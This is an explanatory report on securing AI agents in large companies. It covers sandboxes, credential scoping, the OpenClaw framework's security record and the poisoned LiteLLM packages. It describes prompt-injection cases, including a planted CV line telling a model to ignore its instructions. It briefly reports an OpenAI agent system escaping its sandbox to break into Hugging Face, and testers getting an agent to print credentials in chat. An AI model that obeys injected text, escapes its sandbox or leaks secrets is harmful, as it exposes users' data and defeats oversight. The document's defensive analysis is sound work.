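# Sandboxing and Permission Scoping for AI Agents in Large Enterprises

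## Agent frameworks, sandboxes and permissions: the basics

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as running a command, sending mail or querying a database. An agent framework is the software around the model that runs the loop, holds its state and connects the tools. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes a typical office use, in which an agent reads a bug report, writes and tests a fix, and asks a person to review it.

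Large enterprises find agent frameworks hard to deploy mainly because the frameworks pull in a lot of third-party code that nobody at the company has reviewed, and because many of them run with no firm boundary between the agent and the machine, data and credentials around it. A sandbox provides part of that boundary by enforcing limits on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Permission scoping provides another part by giving an agent only the tools, data and credentials its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

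### The agent loop

Suppose an analyst at a large company asks an agent on a work laptop to put next week's weather into a spreadsheet. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other frameworks work in much the same way.

1. The framework builds a prompt, one long text that holds its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the analyst's request.
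2. The framework sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request for a forecast, with the city's latitude and longitude filled in.
3. The framework calls the weather service and appends the reply to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and returns another request, this time to run a short script that writes seven rows into the spreadsheet.
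5. The framework runs the script and appends its output. The model then returns a message to the analyst with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

All the model does in this sequence is produce text. The framework, an ordinary program, opens the files and the network connections, and it does so with whatever rights the operating system gives it. Coding agents commonly run with all the rights of the person who started them, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. For the weather task, that is far too much:

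| | What the process can reach | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file the analyst can open, including saved login keys and cloud credentials | One spreadsheet |
| Network | Any internet address, and any internal system the laptop can reach | The weather service and the model's provider |
| Credentials | Passwords and access tokens in configuration files and in the program's environment | At most a key for each of those two services |
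| Programs | Any command the analyst could run, including package installers | One script that edits a spreadsheet |

The middle column shows the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage it could do if it went wrong or someone took control of it. The principle of least privilege is to shrink that column until it matches the one on the right.

Setting permissions for ordinary software is a familiar job. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can declare its permissions once, at installation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why agents are harder, with the example of posting a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in the user's session. Nobody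 can write that rule in advance, because it depends on a request the user has just typed. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change again, and the prompt now contains text that strangers wrote.

### Tools, skills, plugins and MCP

The weather tool in the example probably came from outside the framework. Bolin's sample list of Codex tools includes a forecast tool from an outside server, which connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Frameworks also accept skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that skills are meant to let an agent assemble its behaviour from tested pieces instead of improvising every step. A skill for the analyst's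 company might contain the company's spreadsheet format and a script that applies it. A plugin, by contrast, is third-party code that loads into the framework itself.

Some frameworks also have a gateway, a long-running process that receives messages, holds sessions and passes work to the agent. The analyst could then send the weather request from a chat app on a phone, and the agent would do the work on another machine. The gateway usually has to hold the credentials for every chat account and service it connects.

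A product can truthfully advertise a sandbox that covers only some of these pieces and leaves most third-party code outside. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only its own command-running tool and leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits. The forecast tool in the example would therefore run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA found that in many products, skill scripts, MCP start-up commands and "hooks" (commands that run automatically on certain events) also often run outside the sandbox that surrounds the command line.

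Skills and tool descriptions pose a further risk even when they contain no code, because the model follows the instructions in them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare them to code that a program loads while running. Web browsers have loaded scripts from other sites this way for decades, but browsers track which address each script came from and confine it accordingly. Agents generally do neither. The comparison covers MCP descriptions, Anthropic's skills and the add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs by default with its user's full access.

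### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In the weather example, this could happen at step 3. Anyone who can edit the forecast text could add a sentence telling the agent to send another file to an outside address, and the analyst might never see it.

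Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in a single sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Nothing in its design marks the analyst's request as an instruction and the forecast as information. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that results from different tools land in the same context, whereas an operating system would keep separate programs' memory apart. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

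Training models to ignore all outside instructions would not work either, because agents need some of them. For example, a tool's documentation comes from outside, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites an older benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a success rate of 0.1% for single attempts on a fixed set of attacks from such competitions, and 1.0% when the attacker gets 15 tries.

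The fixed set makes the model look more resistant than it is, since a real attacker can revise an attack after each failure. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios, and gave it 200 tries at each. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when additional filters inspected tool results for injected instructions. This test is harsher than most real attacks, because real attackers rarely know the target system so well and repeated failures may expose them. Without the filters, the attacker succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from a lower tier of Anthropic's range.

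Even the lowest of these rates is a concern at a large company, because an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that if a guard refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

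David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker may get direct use of any tool the agent has, and should rely on limits that don't involve a language model. This rules out the precaution NVIDIA's security testers saw most often, a line in the prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour. It also rules out relying on a second model to judge the first. NVIDIA reports that such judges tend to approve commands that install packages or run tests because programmers use them routinely, even though an attacker who influences these commands can make them run anything.

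### Kinds of isolation

A limit that involves no language model can be enforced at several levels. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is the part of the host machine that matters most here. It controls files, memory and devices. Programs reach it through system calls, and anyone who takes over the kernel controls the machine.

The easiest limit to add is a check inside the framework. Before running a command, the framework compares it with a list or asks the user to approve it. But once the command has started another program, the framework cannot monitor what that program does. According to NVIDIA, attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to perform a forbidden action. Users who face many approval requests also start to accept them without reading them.

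An operating-system process sandbox enforces access rules in the kernel. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux can confine a program, and every program it starts, to certain folders. The weather script could then write only to the spreadsheet's folder. But it would still make system calls to the host's kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any permitted call could give an attacker control of the machine.

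A container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network. The analyst's home folder is not visible inside the container unless someone mounts it (makes it available) there. But containers normally share the host's kernel, so on a server running many of them, "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them" (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes (a widely used system for running containers across many servers), says that a standard container is too weak for agents that run code they have generated.

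gVisor, an open-source project, puts an intermediate kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is itself an ordinary program. It intercepts each system call from the container and handles the call itself, turning to the host only for a narrow set of operations. To break out, an attacker would have to defeat both kernels, which share no code, according to gVisor's own documentation. The documentation also lists what gVisor leaves open, including attacks that exploit the shared processor and misuse of anything the sandbox may legitimately reach. Some programs run more slowly or not at all. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment, measured 2 to 5 milliseconds of delay for each new network connection and 20 to 40% slower file reads. A response from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice.

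A virtual machine (VM) is an isolated computer in software with its own kernel. The agent's code never touches the host's kernel directly, so an attacker has to break the hypervisor, the program that runs the VM, to reach the host. MicroVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, are VMs stripped down so that a new one can start for each job.

The table gives approximate start-up times from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, who built the fastest of the process sandboxes in their comparison.

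| Isolation | What the agent's code still shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks inside the framework | Everything the user can reach | None to speak of |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any permitted files | 6–30 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel, and any mounted folders | 300 ms |
| Container with gVisor | A narrow part of the kernel, the processor, and any mounted folders | 200 ms |
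| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor, the hardware, and any mounted folders | 100 ms |

A stronger sandbox does not necessarily take longer to start. Memory is a better measure of a VM's overhead, since each VM needs its own kernel and its own reserved share of the machine. gVisor, which competes with VMs, emphasises this overhead in *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. NVIDIA still recommends full virtualisation and considers the overhead modest next to the time a model takes to respond. The ranking by strength is also less precise than the table suggests. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) rates containers below microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with either, because the answer depends on the attack.

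In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents mostly through personal and university contacts, so the figure is weak evidence of how common sandboxing is.

### Where code runs, where data can go, and what credentials allow

When people say that an agent "runs in a sandbox", they usually specify only where its code runs, though they often treat this as settling its security. If the weather agent runs in a VM with the analyst's documents folder mounted and open internet access, the laptop is well protected but the documents are not, because the agent can send them anywhere. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary that protects the host from the one that protects the data inside the sandbox.

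Egress control addresses the second problem by limiting where a program may send data over the network. NVIDIA advises blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only the addresses the task requires. Wang and Zheng note that one network address may serve many sites, so a rule that permits a trusted service's address can also allow connections to an attacker's site. Capable agents may also find ways around the controls. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent system exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

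Credentials are a separate problem because an agent with a valid token can misuse it without escaping the sandbox. If the weather agent holds a token for the analyst's whole mailbox and may contact the mail server, it can read and send mail from inside the strictest VM, and the server will treat its requests as authorised. Secrets can also leak through permitted channels. In some systems, network controls stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending credentials out directly, so they got the agent to print them in the chat window. NVIDIA advises keeping long-lived secrets out of the agent's environment entirely and issuing a short-lived token with narrow rights when a task needs one.

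Splitting a task into a chain of separately confined stages, as Wang and Zheng describe, can help with all of this. In the weather task, one stage would contact the weather service and have no access to files. It would pass the forecast to a second stage, which could write to the spreadsheet but have no network connection. An injected instruction in the forecast might still spoil the spreadsheet, but it could not send the analyst's files anywhere. Many real tasks are hard to split this cleanly because a single step may need private data, outside text and a network connection at once.

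*Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), divides the field more finely, into seven layers that also include limits on computing resources, control over individual actions, and monitoring.

### Dependencies, lockfiles and inventories

Isolation limits what bad code can do, but a company also wants to know what code it is running, which is hard with agent frameworks. The script in the weather example might use a library that edits spreadsheets. That library is a direct dependency, a package the project lists by name. Any packages the library itself needs, such as one for compressing files and another for reading dates, are transitive dependencies. A project with a few dozen direct dependencies can easily have hundreds of transitive ones, written by people its developers have never heard of. Each package runs with the same rights as the program that loads it, and some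 run code during installation.

Projects often specify a range of package versions, such as "2.1 or later", so two installations a day apart can produce different software. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every direct and transitive package, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The installer rejects anything that does not match. A lockfile ensures that the company gets the same code each time, but it does not protect against code that was already malicious when the lockfile was written.

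A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the components and versions inside a finished product. It is mainly useful when researchers announce that one version of a package is compromised, because a company can search its inventories and know within minutes which systems contain that version.

Both tools are less reliable with agents because agents add code while they run. An agent that lacks a spreadsheet library may install one, and a lockfile or inventory made at deployment won't list it. Models also sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist, and attackers can publish malware under those names. NVIDIA recommends letting agents install packages only from repositories the company has validated.

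### What a large company asks of any software

Enterprise security teams mostly require the same things of agents as they do of a payroll system or a database. They want an inventory of what is in the product, including direct and transitive dependencies. For an agent, the inventory also has to cover skills, plugins and MCP servers.

Enterprises want to keep users separate, so that one employee cannot reach another's data through a shared system. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual employees' credentials and would answer any authorised user on the internal network. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, since a reused sandbox can carry one user's data over to the next. Least privilege addresses the same concern by requiring that an agent acting for an analyst have no more permissions than the analyst, and preferably far fewer.

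A company has to set policy centrally, because it can't enforce that policy if each employee can switch off the sandbox or approve any action. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden files and addresses that no local setting or user approval can override.

Security teams also need logs that show who asked for what, which tools the agent called and what the tools returned. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The agent should not be able to alter the logs.

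Finally, somebody has to patch the product quickly when a flaw appears. Containers and process sandboxes depend on an up-to-date host kernel, and a lockfile keeps a vulnerable package in place until someone updates the file, tests the result and redeploys.

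## OpenClaw: an agent that runs with its user's full access by default

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people message through chat apps such as Slack or Telegram. It can read mail, browse the web, edit files and run commands on its owner's computer, and can do so on a schedule, even while the owner is asleep. Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Austria, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January.

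Within weeks the project had over 100,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. By April it had 363,000, according to the United Nations University article *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026). Willison (2026) noted on 15 February that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. OpenClaw has since announced that foundation, a US non-profit with full-time staff. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the project's technical decisions while working at OpenAI. Microsoft has built an office agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's code.

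### One gateway and one trusted operator

OpenClaw's gateway holds the chat connections, settings, credentials and the interface for controlling the agent. When someone sends a message from Telegram, an adapter for that platform checks the sender against a list and passes the message to the gateway, which starts the agent loop. If the model outputs a command, the gateway forwards it to a process that runs it on the user's machine.

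By default, that process runs the command with no sandbox and without asking for approval, so the agent can reach nearly everything its user can. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the developers assume that whoever controls the gateway is trusted. They support one trust boundary per gateway and tell anyone who needs more to run more gateways.

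In May 2026 the OpenClaw security guide described a personal assistant with a single user. It now also allows a team whose members trust each other, and version 2.0 added shared sessions that colleagues can open and take over. The security boundary has not changed. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* points out that the sharing controls do not isolate users from one another.

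### Two employees on one gateway

Suppose a company installs one gateway on a server, keeps the default settings and lets two employees use it. Dana, in human resources, asks the agent to draft a letter dismissing a colleague. Luis, in sales, should never see it.

Luis can get it by asking the agent. By default, any OpenClaw agent outside a sandbox has tools to list, search and read every session on the gateway. Even if Luis means no harm, a customer's email could contain an injected instruction to search the transcripts, and the agent might follow it. If Dana has connected the agent to the personnel database, Luis can use that connection too, because everyone who can message an agent shares its tools. UNU adds that OpenClaw's default session mode puts all conversations into one shared context, so one user's history, files and keys become visible to another.

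Sandboxing Luis's sessions helps, because by default a sandboxed session can see only itself and the sessions it started. Sandboxing only Dana's sessions doesn't protect the letter, because agents outside a sandbox can still read sandboxed transcripts. The company could also restrict the session tools for everyone, or give Luis a role that hides other people's sessions. But OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes such controls as guardrails within one trusted group. The gateway uses a session's identifier only to route messages, not to decide who may read the session. A developer who blogs as liyouqi tried to keep users apart inside one gateway by labelling their requests, but found that context still sometimes crossed between them.

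The supported solution is to give Dana and Luis separate gateways and credentials, and preferably separate operating-system accounts or machines. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental command, `fleet`, that creates a "cell" for each user or organisation. A cell is a complete gateway in a locked-down container with its own storage and access token. Cells keep Dana's data from Luis, but they don't restrict outbound traffic, and the host's administrator can read everything in them. `fleet` manages only one host, so a large company would need something else to coordinate many hosts.

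Separate gateways can be inexpensive. UNU gives each user a separate workspace, shuts it down after 30 minutes without activity, and puts the cost for 300 to 400 registered users at under $450 a month. Trilogy AI's *From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a similar company system on Amazon's cloud, in which every user has a separate container, storage volume and set of secrets.

### The security record

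In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal a user's access token and take full control of OpenClaw. SecurityWeek reported the flaw on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Many more followed. The project publishes a security advisory on GitHub for each flaw it accepts, and the total has grown as follows:

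| Date in 2026 | Advisories |
|---|---|
| 15 April | 470 |
| 30 April | 535 |
| 15 May | 602 |
| 27 August | 647 |

The April figures come from Suwansathit and colleagues and from a post by Steinberger on the OpenClaw blog. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) took the May figure directly from GitHub's database, and the August figure is OpenClaw's own.

None of these figures is a count of CVEs, which are numbered entries in an international catalogue of software flaws. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a classification scheme for agents, reports that public trackers listed over 100 advisories for OpenClaw in the first five months after it went viral, but only about ten published CVEs. Security vendors reached larger totals by counting differently. A claim that OpenClaw had over 100 CVEs by May 2026 may therefore be based on advisories.

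New advisories slowed sharply after May. Steinberger says fewer reports are arriving because the developers have hardened the system. The slowdown may also be partly due to timing, since the project went nearly seven weeks without a release before version 2.0, and developers often hold back an advisory until users can install the fix.

The locations of the flaws are more useful to a security team than the total. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by component:

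| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 26% |
| Chat platform adapters | 119 | 25% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 15% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 1% |

Many of the flaws share a cause. The chat adapters identified approved senders by details that users can change on the chat platform. The command rules allowed or blocked commands based on their text, and researchers found several unrelated ways to disguise a forbidden command as a permitted one. Suwansathit and colleagues also traced how three flaws, none rated critical, combined to give an attacker control of the host. They attribute this to OpenClaw checking trust separately at each point instead of enforcing a single policy, so fixing one component does not stop attacks that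 cross several.

Users report similar problems. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues that described concrete security concerns. They found mainly failures of access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. They recorded the problems users run into but did not check whether anyone could exploit them, so their results don't measure how many vulnerabilities the software has.

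### Why an advisory count is not a safety score

An advisory records a flaw that someone found, reported and usually fixed, so the latest version has few of the 647 flaws left, though a version from February still has most of those that existed then. The count also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Steinberger writes that a flaw in OpenClaw has become "a career trophy", and that many reports describe nothing exploitable. The project received 1,309 reports by 30 April and closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that their senders marked critical.

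Those rejections come from the developers of the criticized software, who use their own definition of a vulnerability. They take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They also take no action on reports that one user's agent can read another's sessions by default, so Luis could read Dana's letter without adding to the total. Their definition probably also helps explain why only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads, even though prompt injection is among the most serious risks to any agent.

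Advisory counts are also an unreliable way to compare the safety of different products. On 27 August the rival Hermes Agent had no advisories in its GitHub repository, but outside organisations had published CVEs for it. OpenClaw's developers warn against using the two products' counts to judge which is safer.

### Installations exposed to the internet

An exposed installation is one that answers connections from the public internet. Anyone who gets past its login can control the agent, and some installations have had no working login. Published counts vary widely:

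- Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw exposed installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week in early 2026, according to VentureBeat.
- SecurityScorecard, which also scanned the internet, found 40,214 installations on 28,663 network addresses. This figure comes second-hand from a security blog, Hacker Noob Tips' *Is OpenClaw Really a Dumpster Fire?*
- UNU gives 135,000 for early 2026 without describing a method.
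- *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 by August, of which attackers could take over more than 15,000 through known flaws.

Part of the increase must be real, because the number of users grew greatly. But SecurityScorecard's two figures differ by more than 11,000 because one counts installations and the other counts addresses. The counts can't be combined to show a trend. The Censys figures are the best evidence of early growth because they come from one company over one week.

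Reports also conflict on the cause. VentureBeat wrote that the gateway accepted connections from any network by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes this, and that it refuses wider access without a working login. The default may have changed between the two accounts. Help Net Security reports that setup in version 2.0 stops if it would expose OpenClaw without a login.

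### How companies reacted

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, restricted OpenClaw on the systems it manages. Jim Gumbley, an information security officer there, wrote in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* in February 2026 that the company had to protect its data, but he doubted that it could keep the restriction indefinitely if such agents proved as productive as their advocates claimed. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, called OpenClaw a research project in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* and wrote that companies could run it safely only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. Microsoft advised treating it as untrusted code and evaluating it only in full isolation, according to Penligent, a security vendor. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reported that China's industry ministry also issued a warning.

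Employees installed OpenClaw anyway, according to data VentureBeat cites from Bitdefender's security software on business computers. Staff set it up with a single command and gave it access to Slack, Gmail and SharePoint. The data show that unapproved use happened but not how common it was, because VentureBeat gives no number of companies or installations. Bitdefender also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells protection against such use. McKerchar expected a plain ban to frustrate staff and lead some to ignore it, and recommended combining a ban with approved tools and a route for experiments.

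For such experiments, Gumbley advises using a cloud VM or a separate machine, with much the same limits on network access and credentials as NVIDIA recommends. VentureBeat suggests testing for a month with throwaway accounts and invented data on Cloudflare's servers, which cost $7 to $10 a month. These trials are cheap and safe, but a company can't learn from them how the agent would behave with its real mail and files.

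Other companies have moved towards adoption. Steinberger says some run OpenClaw in production and help to secure it. In September, Watt gave enterprise readiness and security as reasons for Red Hat's support (*Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, 2026).

### The project's reply

Steinberger replies that critics judge OpenClaw as something it was never meant to be. He says it is for "one trusted person per agent", and that companies should split agents and credentials between groups and turn on sandboxing. His main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a paper for which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that they disabled guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and broad command access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The objection is fair about the guardrails and administrator rights, but weaker about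 the sandbox and command access, since ordinary users also get no sandbox and unrestricted commands by default.

The project offers no enterprise edition. Its developers say that one product can serve as a personal assistant or a hardened team system, and that only the configuration differs. They also publish a frank list headed "What we do not claim". Besides the defaults and the single trust boundary, it covers these limits:

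- Plugins run inside the gateway's own process, with no sandbox.
- The list of permitted network addresses binds only programs that cooperate with it, unless the commands run in a sandbox.
- Memories that the agent has chosen to keep have no expiry date.
- Roles for individual users are recent enough that an installed version may lack them.

### The hardened setup, setting by setting

The developers recommend six changes for enterprises.

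1. **Turn on the sandbox for every session.** Commands and file tools then run in a Docker container, or in NVIDIA's OpenShell, instead of on the gateway's machine. The default container has no network connection, no administrator rights and a read-only system. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* shows that each agent gets one container by default, so two people using the same agent share it unless the company also chooses one per session. The developers also recommend giving the sandbox read-only access to the agent's working folder. This is looser than the sandbox's default, which hides the folder, but the agent can't damage the files.

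2. **Choose a restricted mode for each session.** The options are `guarded` and `workspace`, and only an administrator can grant `full`. A session with no mode falls back on the general rules for tools and commands, so a company has to tighten those as well.

3. **Control who can reach the gateway.** The company puts it behind a private network or a proxy that checks each user's identity. It then assigns roles, with a default role that permits nothing. A role limits which agents a person may use, which sessions they may see and what they may change. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, leaving roles out of the configuration switches this protection off. Strangers who message the agent receive a pairing code and can't talk to it until someone approves them.

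4. **Replace stored credentials with references.** Settings files then point to a secret instead of containing it, and an automatic check looks for any that remain. This keeps protected keys out of prompts and logs. It doesn't stop a manipulated agent from misusing a service that it is allowed to use.

5. **Record messages and send the logs elsewhere.** The company's central monitoring system receives the records and decides how long to keep them. An attacker who controls the agent would then have more trouble hiding what happened.

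6. **Schedule the built-in security audit.** It compares the settings with the recommended ones and raises an alarm when they drift. It can report that somebody turned off the sandbox, but it can't prevent them from doing so.

Akhond and colleagues grouped 543 pieces of advice from Reddit users into seven strategies, and the hardened setup covers most of them. Its clearest omission is a review of third-party skills and plugins, some of which have been malicious. OpenClaw lets administrators restrict which plugins can load, but the six changes don't include that restriction.

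### Whether hardening answers the objection

Enterprises can reasonably object that OpenClaw is unsafe because it has no firm boundary by default. This is less of a problem where a central team installs and manages it, since the team can configure it as it would a database or any other software. But copies that employees install themselves keep the defaults, because the security team doesn't know they exist.

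Even in a managed installation, the sandbox encloses only part of the system. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the gateway stays on the host, along with any tool an administrator has exempted. About half of the advisories up to April concerned the gateway and the chat adapters, which are outside the sandbox. A company can run the whole installation in a VM to protect the host, but the gateway, its plugins and all its credentials would still share the same VM.

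The network setting is harder to choose, because a sandboxed script with no connection can't send files to an attacker but also can't fetch a weather forecast. Docker's usual alternative is general outbound access, so a company that wants to permit only certain addresses needs OpenShell or its own firewall. Gumbley notes that data could still leave through any permitted address. Email remains a problem in any sandbox, because an inbox combines private information, text from strangers and a way to send messages.

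Sandbox settings also need protection from changes by the agent. The *OpenClaw* entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let a manipulated model with access to the gateway's settings tool change the sandbox policy. The developers fixed it in version 2026.4.20. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* attributes a closely related flaw to the guard's handwritten list of protected settings, which the developers hadn't updated when they added new settings. Sandboxed sessions can't use the settings tool by default, so the hardened setup reduces this risk. UNU went further and had its own platform generate each user's settings, detect any change and restore the original.

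A company that tests each update before installing it would also have struggled to keep OpenClaw up to date. Before version 2.0, the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or roughly one every two days. Version 2.0 then included over 16,000 sets of code changes, about half of all those ever merged into the project.

UNU overcame many of these problems without altering OpenClaw's code, but it had to build the sign-in system, separate workspaces, network limits and 93 automated tests of user isolation itself. It still recommends the default version only for employees on trusted infrastructure. For a large company, OpenClaw's own settings are a useful second layer, but the company has to enforce the boundary between Dana and Luis with systems it runs outside OpenClaw.

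## LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework: poisoned packages

OpenClaw worries companies mostly because it has no firm boundary around the agent. The third-party code inside agent frameworks is a separate problem, which attackers exploited several times in 2026. They published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that several agent frameworks depend on, in March and again in October. In November, someone did the same to Microsoft's official Python package for building agents. None of these attacks needed a flaw in the package itself, because the attackers had gained the ability to publish under a trusted name. Anyone who then installed the newest version ran their code.

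LiteLLM lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other providers through one interface. A company can also run it as a proxy, a server that forwards model requests from all the company's applications. Python programmers usually install it from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and they do so 15 to 20 million times a week.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

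The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test code and publish new versions.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's pipeline in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the replacement took a few days, and that Aqua later admitted an attacker with one working token could have used it to steal the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy. The scans continued to produce normal results while the code copied keys and passwords from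 the pipelines that ran Trivy.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three reasons why the malicious scanner could do so much damage there.

- The pipeline installed whichever version of Trivy was newest. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that it didn't check the download against a known fingerprint.
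- Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

A scanner never needs to publish a release, so least privilege would have kept the publishing credentials away from it.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. They left the source code on GitHub untouched, so inspecting it would not have revealed the malware. In 1.82.7 the malware ran when LiteLLM's proxy started. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for AI models, and sent them to the attackers. They also tried to spread to other servers and install a backdoor.

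Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware by accident. McMahon was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malware started so many processes that it crashed the machine. Trend Micro thinks the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks without that bug.

### How long the releases were live, and who installed them

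Published accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Trend Micro gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI received the files and blocked them. LiteLLM's figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's account, in which the first report of malware arrived 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM advises users to check anything they installed before 16:00 UTC, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the files. A company searching its records should use that later cutoff.

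Users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal traffic and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version instead of a pinned version.

The number of affected companies is much less certain, because one build pipeline can download the same package many times a day. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded, and may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never fetched a malicious version.

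Many people had LiteLLM on their machines only because other software had installed it. Five projects moved to exclude the malicious versions on the same day: the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands; DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls; MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments; and Arize Phoenix, which monitors AI applications. Their response shows that installing these projects could also install LiteLLM, but not that any of them delivered the malware to a user.

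LiteLLM's official container image was safe, because it specifies the exact version of each package inside it.

### The October attack on LiteLLM

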